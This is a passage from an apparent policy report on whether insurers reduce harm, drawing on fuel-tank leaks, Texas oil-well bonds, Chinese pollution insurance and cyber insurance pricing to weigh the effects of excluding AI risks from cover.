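A premium also gives managers a reason to care now about accidents that may be years away. Managers often stay in a job for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so they may gain little by preventing a rare disaster. Suppose a manager at the solvent firm plans to leave after four years and cuts safety spending from $1.61 million a year to nothing, which raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 5%. There is still an 81% chance that no accident happens before the manager leaves, in which case the cut looks like a saving of $6.4 million.

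With full insurance and θ = 1, the premium would rise from $1 million to $5 million a year once the insurer noticed the cut. The cut would then cost the firm an extra $2.39 million a year, and the manager would have to explain it at the next budget meeting. Even if the premium reflected only half the added risk, it would rise by $2 million, which is more than the saving. In the earlier model, a firm run by such a manager has a low m.

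During the 1980s, many American states refused workers' compensation insurers some of the premium increases they asked for. In *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance*, Harrington and Danzon used data from 24 states to test whether this weakened employers' incentives to control losses. They found that losses tended to grow faster when regulators suppressed premiums. But regulators often held premiums down because losses were already growing fast, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

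Insurers can be short-sighted too. An underwriter may win business today by charging too little for a risk whose claims will arrive in twenty years, leaving the losses to a successor. The premium is then too low to change anyone's decisions.

### Do insurers prevent harm, or only contain the harm they cause?

Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with government regulators and think insurers often do better. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, while a regulator usually doesn't. Insurers can also use prices rather than orders, so the companies that can reduce risk most cheaply reduce it the most. Pollution insurers, for example, have offered discounts of up to 30% to customers that join private environmental schemes with on-site audits. The next section covers the article's strongest measured result, on leaks from fuel tanks. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that some insurance still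 reduces care. They present their cases as examples, so we can't tell from the article how common success is.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of this work only limits the moral hazard that insurance creates. They argue, for instance, that a deductible just leaves part of the loss uninsured, so it shouldn't count as something insurers do for safety. They also doubt that insurers have enough incentive to do more than that. If an insurer spends $1 million teaching chemical plants to prevent leaks, its rivals can offer the safer plants a lower premium because they didn't pay for the training.

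Directors' and officers' insurance is among the sceptics' best cases. *Changing Guards* (Verstein, 2022) finds that these insurers shield executives from liability for bad management and encourage wasteful settlements, even though they lose money when executives misbehave and so have reason to watch them closely. Verstein argues that insurers do this because they expect to keep the customer and recover today's losses through later premiums. They also didn't insist on auditors they trust as a condition of cover, though a legal scholar Verstein quotes observed in 2002 that they could easily do so.

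Insurers helped make cars safer, but insurance can also lead people to drive less carefully. A 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of this moral hazard among drivers who became insured.

*Outsourcing Regulation* partly answers Abraham and Schwarcz's article, though it appeared ten years earlier. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from any loss it prevents until the policy ends. It can also attract customers by finding cheap precautions and lowering the premium. This explains why insurers offer advice that reduces losses within a year better than it explains why they would do research that takes ten. Insurers can share the cost of long research, as they do with crash tests, but Trout calls such cooperation the exception. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

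Trout argues that even small deductibles can change behavior more than their size suggests. That may be true when comparing one policy with another, but Abraham and Schwarcz are right about exclusions. An excluded firm pays for the whole loss, as if it had an unlimited deductible, so an exclusion can't remove the incentive that a deductible gave it. Their objection is weaker against advice, research and early bills, which a firm doesn't automatically get by going uninsured.

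Avraham and Porat go further than the other critics, arguing in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in keeping risk high, because nobody buys insurance against a danger that has disappeared. They accept that each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers are safer. In a competitive market the short-term interest probably dominates, since no single insurer can do much to keep overall risk high.

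### Fewer lawsuits instead of fewer accidents

A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by making it harder to sue over them, and it has no financial reason to prefer prevention if the legal work costs less.

Shauhin Talesh found in 2015 that insurers covering workplace discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and did less to promote the fair workplaces the law was meant to produce. In cyber insurance, lawyers have sometimes kept investigators' findings from the company that was attacked. Trout considers this kind of behavior the most severe failure of regulation by insurance.

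Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing its care with normal practice in its industry. If one insurer covers the whole industry, a safer method at one company could make all the insurer's other customers look negligent. The insurer then has a reason to bring the worst companies up to the usual standard but less reason to raise that standard.

Strict liability leaves less to argue about. In the 1910s, American states began making employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. Employers also bought better machinery in those years, some of it perhaps at insurers' urging, so the figure doesn't isolate the insurers' effect.

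Refusing cover doesn't remove the incentive to fight claims in court, because an uninsured company also saves money when it wins. But the company loses the help of an insurer with long experience of winning cases at low cost. If the insurer mainly supplied legal tactics, an exclusion might therefore not reduce safety, and could even improve it.

### How other people respond

An exclusion can also affect whether victims pursue a defendant. Abraham notes in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* that an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay a judgment in full. Research by RAND, an American research institute, cited in the policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, found that victims and their lawyers are more likely to pursue defendants who have the money to pay. By some estimates, liability insurers fund 90% of payments to people who win or settle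 injury claims.

Fewer lawsuits would further weaken an uninsured firm's incentive to spend on safety. If victims sued the $40 million firm only half as often after it lost its cover, it would have $20 million at stake and would spend nothing on safety. But some of the lawsuits no longer filed would be weak. The memo also describes a study in which courts dismissed a larger share of shareholder suits after companies had to disclose their premiums for directors' and officers' cover, which suggests that visible insurance attracts weak cases.

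There is fairly good evidence that a defendant's money attracts lawsuits. But these studies did not track firms that lost their cover, so we can't conclude from them that an exclusion would deter many lawsuits. Any deterrent effect should be largest for small firms, because victims have good reason to sue a company with billions in the bank whether or not it is insured.

Customers might also hide their use of AI. Suppose the restaurant group uses a chatbot to answer questions about allergens, and a diner falls ill after a wrong answer. If the policy excludes AI, the insurer pays when a waiter gave the answer but may not when the chatbot did. The group then has a reason to keep poor records of its chatbot, which make the next mistake harder to prevent. The Cato Institute article explains that insurers often check an application form only after a claim, and can cancel the policy and refuse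 to pay if they find an important falsehood. But that does little about records the customer never kept. It is plausible that exclusions lead customers to hide their use of AI in this way, but the idea is mostly untested.

When insurers refuse cover, governments may offer guarantees. The United States did this for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, when insurers withdrew cover that banks required for building projects. A company that expects such help has less reason to be careful. If the government charges a flat fee, the guarantee works like insurance with θ = 0, and the company can end up taking less care than it would with no cover. Past cases suggest that governments step in when a refusal threatens a large part of the economy, but they give no reason to expect a rescue for a restaurant whose insurer excludes its chatbot.

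### When insurers are most likely to reduce harm

Trout tries to settle the dispute by working out when insurers reduce harm on balance. He bases his answer mainly on economic theory and past cases, and doesn't try to measure the size of the effects. His employer, an AI insurer, would benefit if policymakers came to rely on insurance, although he completed the research before joining and the company did not fund it.

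Trout expects less room for improvement when a product injures the people who buy it, because customers avoid products they know to be dangerous. There is more room when the victims are strangers and the accident is rare and catastrophic, since firms tend to ignore such accidents and may be unable to pay for them.

The insurer must also find prevention worthwhile. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, while small customers mostly get standard terms. Clear and stable liability rules help because they let the insurer predict which precautions will save it money. Long delays between exposure and lawsuits weaken the insurer's incentive. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, too late for a higher premium to change how anyone handled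 it.

Trout finds the best record among mutuals, which their policyholders own, and among insurers that specialize in one industry. He also favors concentrated markets, where an insurer that pays for research has fewer rivals to copy it. In directors' and officers' insurance, however, Verstein blames long relationships between insurers and customers for weak oversight and proposes forcing companies to change insurers. The size of the loss may reconcile the two views. An insurer can recover a modest settlement through a few years of higher premiums, but it could hardly do so after a catastrophe, so it has more reason to prevent one.

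Insurers are therefore most useful for the catastrophic risks they most want to exclude. Trout thinks they will rarely cover such risks for a new technology unless governments push them to. A small business loses less when its silent AI cover ends, because its insurer probably never inspected its AI systems or advised it about them.

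## What do environmental risks show about insured and uninsured firms?

Insurers began excluding pollution from ordinary liability policies about fifty years before they began excluding AI. Pollution is a good test of the theory because many of the firms that cause it are too small to pay for the damage. Several American states keep detailed records of leaks, spills and abandoned wells, which economists have used to compare firms before and after their insurance changed. China's pollution insurance schemes provide some of the best evidence against the theory.

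### The pollution exclusions

Until the early 1970s, standard American liability policies covered most pollution because nothing in them excluded it. In 1973, insurers changed the standard form to exclude pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". They wanted to keep covering damage from a burst pipe, but not from a factory that had leaked solvents for twenty years. Policyholders argued that "sudden" only meant unexpected, and some courts agreed. In 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up old waste sites even if they had broken no rules at the time. Insurers then introduced the much broader "absolute pollution exclusion" in 1986.

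*Environmental liability on the verge of becoming compulsory in China*, by the reinsurer Peak Re, links the exclusions of the 1980s to a sharp rise in pollution cases and in the compensation awarded. Firms that still wanted cover had to buy a separate environmental policy, which most countries did not require.

Some firms formed insurance companies with others in their industry, and Congress made this easier in 1986. Governments also required financial cover for a few hazards, including fuel tanks and oil wells, where the firms responsible often could not afford the cleanup.

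It is hard to tell whether the exclusions made firms more careful, because Congress was expanding liability in the same years. A factory that began storing its waste more safely in 1987 may have been reacting to Superfund. Fuel tanks allow a cleaner comparison because neighboring states had the same federal rules but came to insure their tanks differently.

### Fuel tanks in three states

A filling station keeps its fuel in two to six underground tanks. Before 1990, nearly all of them were single-walled bare steel, and they rusted over the years. In the early to mid-1990s, cleaning up a leak that the owner caught early typically cost $60,000 to $100,000. A leak that the owner missed could spread into drinking water and force a town to close its wells. Many stations were small businesses, and a substantial leak could easily cost more than all their future profits.

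In 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required tank owners to prove that they could pay for leaks. They could buy a private policy covering at least $1 million per incident or join a state fund that offered similar cover. Large fuel companies could instead carry the risk themselves if they passed a financial test. Private insurers sold little of this cover in the 1980s and charged a lot for it. They often turned down tanks that fell short of new federal standards, even though the law gave owners of existing tanks until 1998 to meet the corrosion standard. Station owners complained that the rules would put them out of business, and many states set up funds to help them.

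*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which all created nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. Owners typically paid such funds $100 per tank a year, and a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon covered most of the cost. The fee was the same for a new double-walled tank as for an old one about to leak. In the earlier model, this is cover with θ = 0.

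The funds required owners to follow the technical standards, but officials rarely refused to pay those who hadn't. An EPA official told the economists that owners and state legislators saw cleanup money as an entitlement. Refusing to pay would also have left the leaked fuel in the ground. A government fund may therefore find it harder than a private insurer to make cover conditional on safety.

By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds could not pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon and kept its fund going. Michigan needed another $234 million, and voters opposed a higher tax, so in 1994 the legislature decided to close the fund to new claims. From July 1, 1995, tank owners in Michigan had to find private insurance. Indiana had set its tax high enough at the start and changed nothing.

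### How private insurers rewarded safer tanks

By then, several private insurers were selling tank insurance, and their prices depended heavily on the equipment. Yin and colleagues collected quotes from three insurers for typical three-tank systems in 1997.

| Tanks | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed 1997, fiberglass, double-walled piping | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
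| Installed 1991, coated steel, corrosion protection | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| Installed 1985, bare steel, corrosion protection | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| Installed 1975, bare steel, no corrosion protection | declined | $3,800 | $5,610 |

Insurer A refused the worst tanks, while the other two charged four to five times as much for them as for the best. Base premiums at Zurich, a large insurer, varied even more widely in 2004, from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

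These differences were large enough to change what a sensible owner would buy. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over thirty years, in present value at a 5% interest rate. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could also save about $3,300 on insurance by replacing them this year instead of next year, which was more than the roughly $2,700 it cost to do the work early. Under a state fund, the same owner would have saved nothing on insurance and had good reason to wait.

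The premium depended much less on whether a station had already leaked. Zurich added 10% if it had settled a claim for a leak and 20% if the claim was still open. For a station with three 25-year-old tanks, the 10% surcharge was about $410 a year. Ten years of it would be only 3% of the $125,000 cost of an average cleanup. Nearly all the reward for safety therefore came from equipment that an insurer could check before a leak. Discounts were also offered to owners who hired outside firms to test and maintain their tanks, which gave insurers some influence over precautions that were harder to see.

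### Did Michigan's tanks leak less?

The three states had recorded about 236,000 tanks, including those that owners had since removed. Yin and colleagues compared leaks in 1990–94 with leaks in 1996–2003, leaving out 1995, the year of the change. The rates below cover all sites that had operated since 1986, including closed ones.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
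|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to improve or remove old tanks. But the rate fell by 3.95 per 100 sites in Michigan and by 2.42 in Illinois. The extra fall of 1.53 was 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across the state's roughly 26,000 sites, that meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

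This estimate assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. Michigan started with more leaks, so it may have had more to gain from the federal rules. If its rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, and the comparison with Indiana gives about 1,600. The effect is still large, but the paper's figure of more than 3,000 is at the high end.

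Stations closed at about the same rate in Michigan and Illinois. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. But Michigan owners closed leak-prone sites sooner, which explains about half of the state's extra improvement over Illinois. The other half came from stations that operated throughout the period. Leaks at these stations fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 sites a year in Michigan, and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The Michigan stations that stayed open also cut their number of tanks by 16%, while those in Illinois barely changed theirs.

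Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners with private insurance hid leaks to keep their premiums down. The penalty for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day, and an insurer could cancel the policy of an owner who concealed one. Buyers also normally test the soil before they take over a site, which could reveal a hidden leak. The surcharge for past leaks was small, so an owner who hid one would have risked the fine and the loss of coverage to save a few hundred dollars a year.

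Michigan's older tanks are a more serious problem for the study. In the early 1990s, Michigan's long-running stations had nearly twice as many tanks over twenty years old as those in Illinois, so more of them were due for replacement regardless of insurance. But the gap between the two states narrowed in 1996, soon after the switch and well before the federal deadline at the end of 1998. Many Illinois sites closed only when that deadline arrived. Private premiums therefore seem to have brought forward some work that the law would have required anyway.

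The other weakness is that only one state in the study changed its system. Even with records of thousands of stations, some other event in Michigan around 1995 could explain the result. Nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and Yin and colleagues suggested repeating the test there.

### Priced cover, flat-fee cover and no cover

The tank study shows fairly convincingly that private insurance with risk-based prices led to fewer leaks than state cover with a flat fee. It does not compare either with having no insurance, because federal law required stations to show that they could pay for leaks in order to operate.

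An uninsured station owner would probably have been more careful than one covered by a state fund. Owners typically spent $100,000 to $200,000 to buy and develop a site, so an average $125,000 cleanup could have cost them most of that investment. Under the fund, they lost only any deductible and the income and equipment it did not cover. Closing the Illinois fund and letting stations go uninsured might therefore have reduced leaks too, but it would also have left more of the pollution for others to clean up.

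It is harder to say whether uninsured stations would have been more careful than privately insured ones. Many owners could have paid the full bill for an ordinary leak, and in that case the earlier model predicts at least as much care without insurance as with it. They could not have paid for a leak that ruined a town's water, so even a premium only roughly matched to risk could have led to more care than no insurance.

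Private premiums may not have reflected the whole risk. After the switch, operating sites in Michigan had 5.78 leaks per 100 sites each year. At $125,000 per leak, the expected annual cost was about $7,200 per site, more than any of the 1997 quotes. The comparison is rough, because some of those leaks may have begun before the policies did. But it suggests that premiums can improve safety without being very accurate, as long as owners can lower them by choosing better equipment.

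### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

A change in Texas comes closer to a comparison between covered and uncovered firms. Operators are supposed to plug, or seal, oil and gas wells that stop producing. An unplugged well can contaminate groundwater and leak methane. Small operators often went bankrupt or disappeared before plugging their wells, leaving the state with "orphan wells."

Texas introduced a partial bond requirement in 1991, but many small producers remained outside it. In June 2001, the state legislature passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond or equivalent security. Producers usually post a surety bond, for which they pay a yearly premium. If a producer abandons its wells, the surety company pays the state up to the amount of the bond. Premiums depended on the producer's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic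 Association's *Risky business* (2019).

Texas phased in its bond requirement from March 2002. Each firm needed a bond when it next renewed its annual license, in a month the state had already assigned. Throughout the following year, some firms therefore had bonds while similar firms did not yet need them. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares the two groups' production in the same month, when they faced the same oil price.

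The smallest firms left the industry in large numbers. The following rates come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”*, where each year runs from March to February.

| Firms by size | Left the industry in 2001 | Left the industry in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
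| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The small firms that stayed also produced less. Among the smallest 80% of firms, oil and gas output fell by about 5% when the bond requirement began to apply to them. Among the smallest 60%, 15.6% of leases (rights to produce oil or gas on a piece of land) moved to a new operator that year, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks this production may have been doing more harm than good.

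Environmental damage fell as well. Small firms that left the industry abandoned about nine unplugged wells for every hundred leases they had operated before the rule, and about three afterwards. Across the state, the number of wells orphaned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 33% among the smallest 80% of firms, weighting firms by their leases. Large firms changed little.

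Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs. This is the least certain of the results, because Boomhower could not reliably match many blowouts to particular firms and so could not show that small firms caused the fall. With Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall is 51%.

Comparing Texas with Louisiana also helps rule out a wider change in the oil industry as the cause. Firms in Louisiana did not start leaving when the Texas rule took effect, and the comparison gives similar results for exits and orphan wells. Boomhower also found that the other oil and gas rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural. The fall in violations is harder to date. Boomhower measured it from June 2001, when the law passed, although no firm needed the new bond until the following March. Firms may have been improving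 their records before asking a surety company for a price, but other changes in mid-2001 could also have contributed.

### How could such small bonds matter?

Texas bonds are far smaller than the harm wells can do. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Texas legislators that the law required a bond of $2 per foot of depth for a single well, or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to ten. Plugging a well had cost an average of $23,000 in recent years. Boomhower puts the total damage from an orphan well at about $120,000, mostly from contaminated groundwater, but warns that the estimate depends on strong assumptions. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Texas holds $565 million in bonds against $37.9 billion in expected cleanup costs.

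The smallest fifth of the firms each earned less than about $27,000 a year from oil and gas. A producer with one 5,000-foot well needed a $10,000 bond, and a surety company had little reason to offer one unless it expected the producer to plug the well. The requirement may therefore have worked more by keeping weak firms out of the industry than by making them pay for the full harm they might cause. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the drillers with the worst environmental records left the industry.

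A surety bond also creates less moral hazard than liability insurance, because the surety company can try to recover from the producer what it paid the state. An insurer normally cannot recover a covered loss from its customer. The Texas results are therefore better evidence for holding firms responsible than for the kind of insurance most businesses buy.

The results also don't mean that a voluntary insurance market would have made these firms safer. As Shavell's model predicts, small producers had little reason to buy cover until the law required it. If insurers had announced in 2000 that they would no longer cover such producers, most of the firms would have carried on as before.

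A refusal has a much larger effect once the law requires a bond. The chief executive of M&K Oil, a small Wyoming producer, said in 2025 that the company had tried several times to buy a $25,000 bond but nobody would provide one, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026). M&K had to put up the full amount in cash. Because this put its own money at stake, the refusal may have strengthened its incentive to clean up. But a producer without the cash would have had to stop operating, however careful it was.

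Wyoming has responded with a bonding pool. Michigan's experience suggests that the pool will improve safety more if it charges safer producers less.

Governments also disagree about how large bonds should be. The Biden administration raised the minimum for leases on federal land to $500,000, and in June 2026 the Interior Department moved to cut it to $25,000 to encourage drilling, as Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%* reports. Small bonds make it easier for producers to stay in business but leave taxpayers to pay for more of the cleanup. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds were too small to pay for plugging an average orphan well in 11 of the 13 states it studied.

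### Selling the risk to a weaker company

A large company can pay for its own accidents, so the basic model predicts that losing insurance will not make it less careful. But it may be able to pass the dangerous work to a company that cannot pay. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for signs of this. They compared industries by how much they exposed workers to carcinogens, and estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

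Small companies also do hazardous work for other reasons, such as lower wages or specialist skills, so avoiding liability may not explain the whole increase. The study was also about liability in general, not the loss of insurance. Still, a large company that starts paying for accidents its insurer used to cover has more reason to consider moving hazardous work elsewhere.

Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of oil wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. In a typical year, 8% of wells changed operator, not counting several large mergers. Wells that earned little were more likely to be sold, and the buyers were often smaller than the sellers.

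Some of these sales happen for a good reason: a small firm with low costs may be able to keep an old well going after a large firm would have shut it. But the seller may also want to get rid of the well before it has to pay for plugging. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of the study, puts that cost between $20,000 and $180,000. A buyer with few assets can pay more for the well than it is worth, because the buyer may never plug it.

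Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similarly idle wells that had not been sold. Wells that large firms sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large firms kept. Overall, sold and unsold wells produced about the same amount, so the sales do not seem to have raised output much.

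The wells that firms sell may differ from those they keep. A firm might sell a well because it expects plugging it to be expensive, and the original owner could have left that well unplugged too. The results closely fit the idea that firms sell wells to avoid liability, but they don't show how much of the difference this explains. In Texas in 2002, leases instead moved from small firms to larger ones when the state made it harder to operate without money for the cleanup. The two studies suggest that refusing to insure large firms is more dangerous where small firms can take over their risks without any cover.

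### Moral hazard in China

Some of the best evidence that environmental insurance makes firms less careful comes from China, where different parts of the country introduced pollution liability insurance policies at different times. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, compared firms in places that had adopted a policy with firms in places that had not yet. They found that firms put significantly less effort into treating water pollution after a policy was introduced. The reduction was smaller where regulators supervised firms strictly, and at firms with strong environmental awareness.

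The theory predicts this when θ is low and some firms took care before they were insured. If those firms had later lost their cover, they would probably have treated more of their water. Chen and colleagues note that most earlier research found the opposite, but that most of it studied American firms.

Other Chinese studies are more favorable. *Environmental pollution liability insurance pilot policy and enterprise green transformation* found that a 2008 pilot scheme encouraged listed companies to become greener. *Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance of Health Risk and Corporate Environmental Performance* (2022) also found an improvement, which it attributed to insured firms raising money more easily. These results are weak evidence on whether premiums reward care, because a company that can borrow more cheaply may buy cleaner equipment even if its premium never changes.

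Shenzhen, a manufacturing city in southern China, allows a more direct comparison. Its government named 1,066 companies in ten industries that had to buy pollution insurance, according to the Paulson Institute's *Shenzhen Establishes Pilot for Mandatory Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance*. In *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024) compared the city's electroplating and circuit board factories with Shenzhen industries that did not have to buy insurance, and with factories in a neighboring city that had no such requirement.

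The insurance requirement reduced environmental violations by 0.48 per factory a year, or 72%. Only about half of the factories bought the insurance, and those that did had about 0.09 more violations a year than those that did not. Cassidy and colleagues think moral hazard is a more likely reason for this gap than riskier factories choosing to buy cover, but they describe the evidence as suggestive.

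A rough calculation helps reconcile these two findings. If a fall of 0.48 violations a year was a 72% reduction, a factory would have had about 0.67 a year without the requirement. After the requirement was introduced, insured factories had about 0.23 and uninsured ones about 0.14. Both groups had become much more careful, but the insured factories had improved slightly less.

The uninsured factories probably improved because they expected to buy insurance eventually and knew that a record of violations could make it more expensive. A firm can therefore respond to risk-based pricing before it has a policy, and a blanket exclusion would remove this incentive too. But the extra violations at insured factories suggest that an exclusion would also remove some moral hazard. In Shenzhen, the effect of the incentive seems to have been several times larger than that of moral hazard, though the city's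 regulators may have watched these industries more closely once they were on the list.

### Why insurance helped in Michigan but not everywhere in China

Differences in pricing probably explain part of the disagreement, since few insurance schemes reward safer equipment as strongly as Michigan's private insurers did. Wu (2025), in *A Study on the Impact of Environmental Liability Insurance*, linked environmental liability insurance to lower industrial carbon emissions in China, but warned that setting premiums too low could make firms less careful.

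Insurance's effect on safety effort also depends on how well the insurer can monitor the firm. An insurer can learn a tank's age, material and number of walls from a form and a visit, and the firm can't secretly make these worse once the policy starts. Wastewater treatment, however, is a running cost, so a factory can save money by turning its equipment down at night, and the insurer may find out only if somebody downstream makes a claim. The weaker effect in strictly supervised parts of China suggests that government inspectors can do some of the monitoring that an insurer does not.

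The kind of pollution also affects what insurers have reason to prevent. The cleanup bill for a leaking tank can usually be traced to the tank's owner, so preventing the leak saves the owner's insurer money. Pollution that spreads through a river from dozens of factories may harm more people but lead to fewer successful claims. Carbon emissions are a more extreme case, since few victims could trace their losses to one factory. If insurance does reduce those emissions, it is more likely to do so through better access to finance or closer supervision than through a liability insurer's efforts to avoid claims.

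## Has cyber insurance improved security?

Michigan's insurers could easily check whether a fuel tank had one wall or two. Computer security is harder to inspect, because a large company has thousands of machines and settings, and attackers change their methods to get around each new defense. Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and computer failures, including what a company owes to others, such as customers whose data was stolen. Many policies also cover the company's own losses, such as ransom payments and income lost while its systems are down. Insurers have sold cyber insurance since the late 1990s, so there are nearly thirty years of evidence on whether they can encourage safety in a technology that keeps changing.

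### From silent cover to separate policies

Before cyber policies existed, a hacked company claimed on whatever insurance it had. Banks' fraud policies named computer fraud, but many other policies covered hacking only implicitly, which the trade later called "silent cyber". Insurers fought such claims in court, and the resulting gaps in ordinary policies made room for separate cyber insurance, according to *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024).

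Insurers disagreed at first about what cyber insurance should cover. Ty Sagalow at AIG wanted to insure income lost when attackers overwhelm a website with traffic, while Chubb expected lawsuits over what companies published online. The main early risk turned out to be stolen personal data. In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their information had been stolen, and more than half of American states had similar laws by 2007. People who received these notices could sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a survey that found that by 2015, the average company with a data breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on the notices.

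Silent cover did not disappear at once. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, and settled with its insurers only in January 2024. But by 2021, stand-alone policies accounted for 63% of American cyber premiums, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023).

A company that lost its silent cover for hacking could usually buy a separate policy that named the risk. This could have improved security, because insurers did not reward good defenses under silent cover but might do so under a separate policy. Whether it did depends on how insurers set the price.

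### How an underwriter prices a cyber policy

American insurers have to file many of their pricing formulas with state regulators. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, collected 26 of these formulas from California. Most calculate the premium by multiplication. In one, a retailer with $50 million of revenue starts from a base rate of $5,225. Choosing a $25,000 deductible multiplies the rate by 0.95, while a $1 million limit and the retailer's industry class leave it unchanged, giving a premium of $4,964. A company of the same size in the riskiest industry class would pay $9,456.

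*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined filings from 2007 to 2017 and found that insurers used similar multipliers to adjust premiums for security. One California insurer asked whether the customer had a written security policy and reviewed it every year. It multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both were no. The table compares examples from several insurers.

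| What changes | Effect on the premium | Highest price relative to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, from under $10 million to $50–100 million | Base rate of $1,914 to $5,225 | 2.7 times |
| Industry class | Multiplier of 0.804 to 1.905 | 2.4 times |
| A characteristic left to the underwriter's judgment | Multiplier often 0.75 to 1.25 | 1.7 times |
| Written security policy | Multiplier of 0.80 to 1.20 | 1.5 times |

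Revenue affects premiums for the largest companies far more than the table suggests, since some insurers charge them 100 times as much as the smallest. Size is a reasonable guide to risk, because a big company has more data to lose. But a company won't shrink to save on insurance, so this part of the premium does little to encourage better security.

Insurers ignored security altogether when pricing the cheapest policies, which were aimed at small businesses. One insurer assumed a 0.20% chance of an attack costing $49,800, added its expenses and profit, and charged every customer $153. This corresponds to θ = 0 in the earlier model.

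A rough calculation shows how much of the difference in risk the more elaborate formulas might capture. SecurityScorecard, which grades companies' security from the outside, says that companies with its worst grade are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those with its best (Oyima-Antseleve 2023, *Ahead of the Breach*). Suppose that breaches cost the same at every company and that the average customer is four times as risky as the best. If the best customer's expected loss is 1, the average customer's is 4 and the worst customer's is 13.8. A multiplier between 0.75 and 1.25 puts an average premium of 4 between 3 and 5, so premiums differ by at most 2, while expected losses differ by as much as 12.8. Dividing 2 by 12.8 gives a θ of about 0.16.

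Some formulas contain several security multipliers. If an underwriter used the full range of four multipliers, each from 0.80 to 1.20, θ could reach about 0.5. The filings therefore allowed insurers to reward good security quite strongly, if they could find out which customers had it.

### Why cyber insurers did little to improve security

In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly did not happen. In their view, insurers helped companies cover the costs of attacks and avoid lawsuits, but did little to make their systems safer.

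They blame poor data first. Companies had to report thefts of personal information but not most other incidents, which they had good reason to keep quiet. Sagalow recalled that AIG priced its early policies by asking technology executives how an attack would compare with a fire, and called the result "a complete guess". More than a decade later, insurers were still telling regulators that they had copied their competitors' rates or borrowed figures from other kinds of insurance.

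Past claims also became outdated when attackers changed their methods, most clearly with ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. Among the schedules that Woods and colleagues collected, 14 offered ransomware cover for an average of $843, compared with $7,211 for basic cyber liability. Within a few years, ransomware had become the insurers' largest source of losses.

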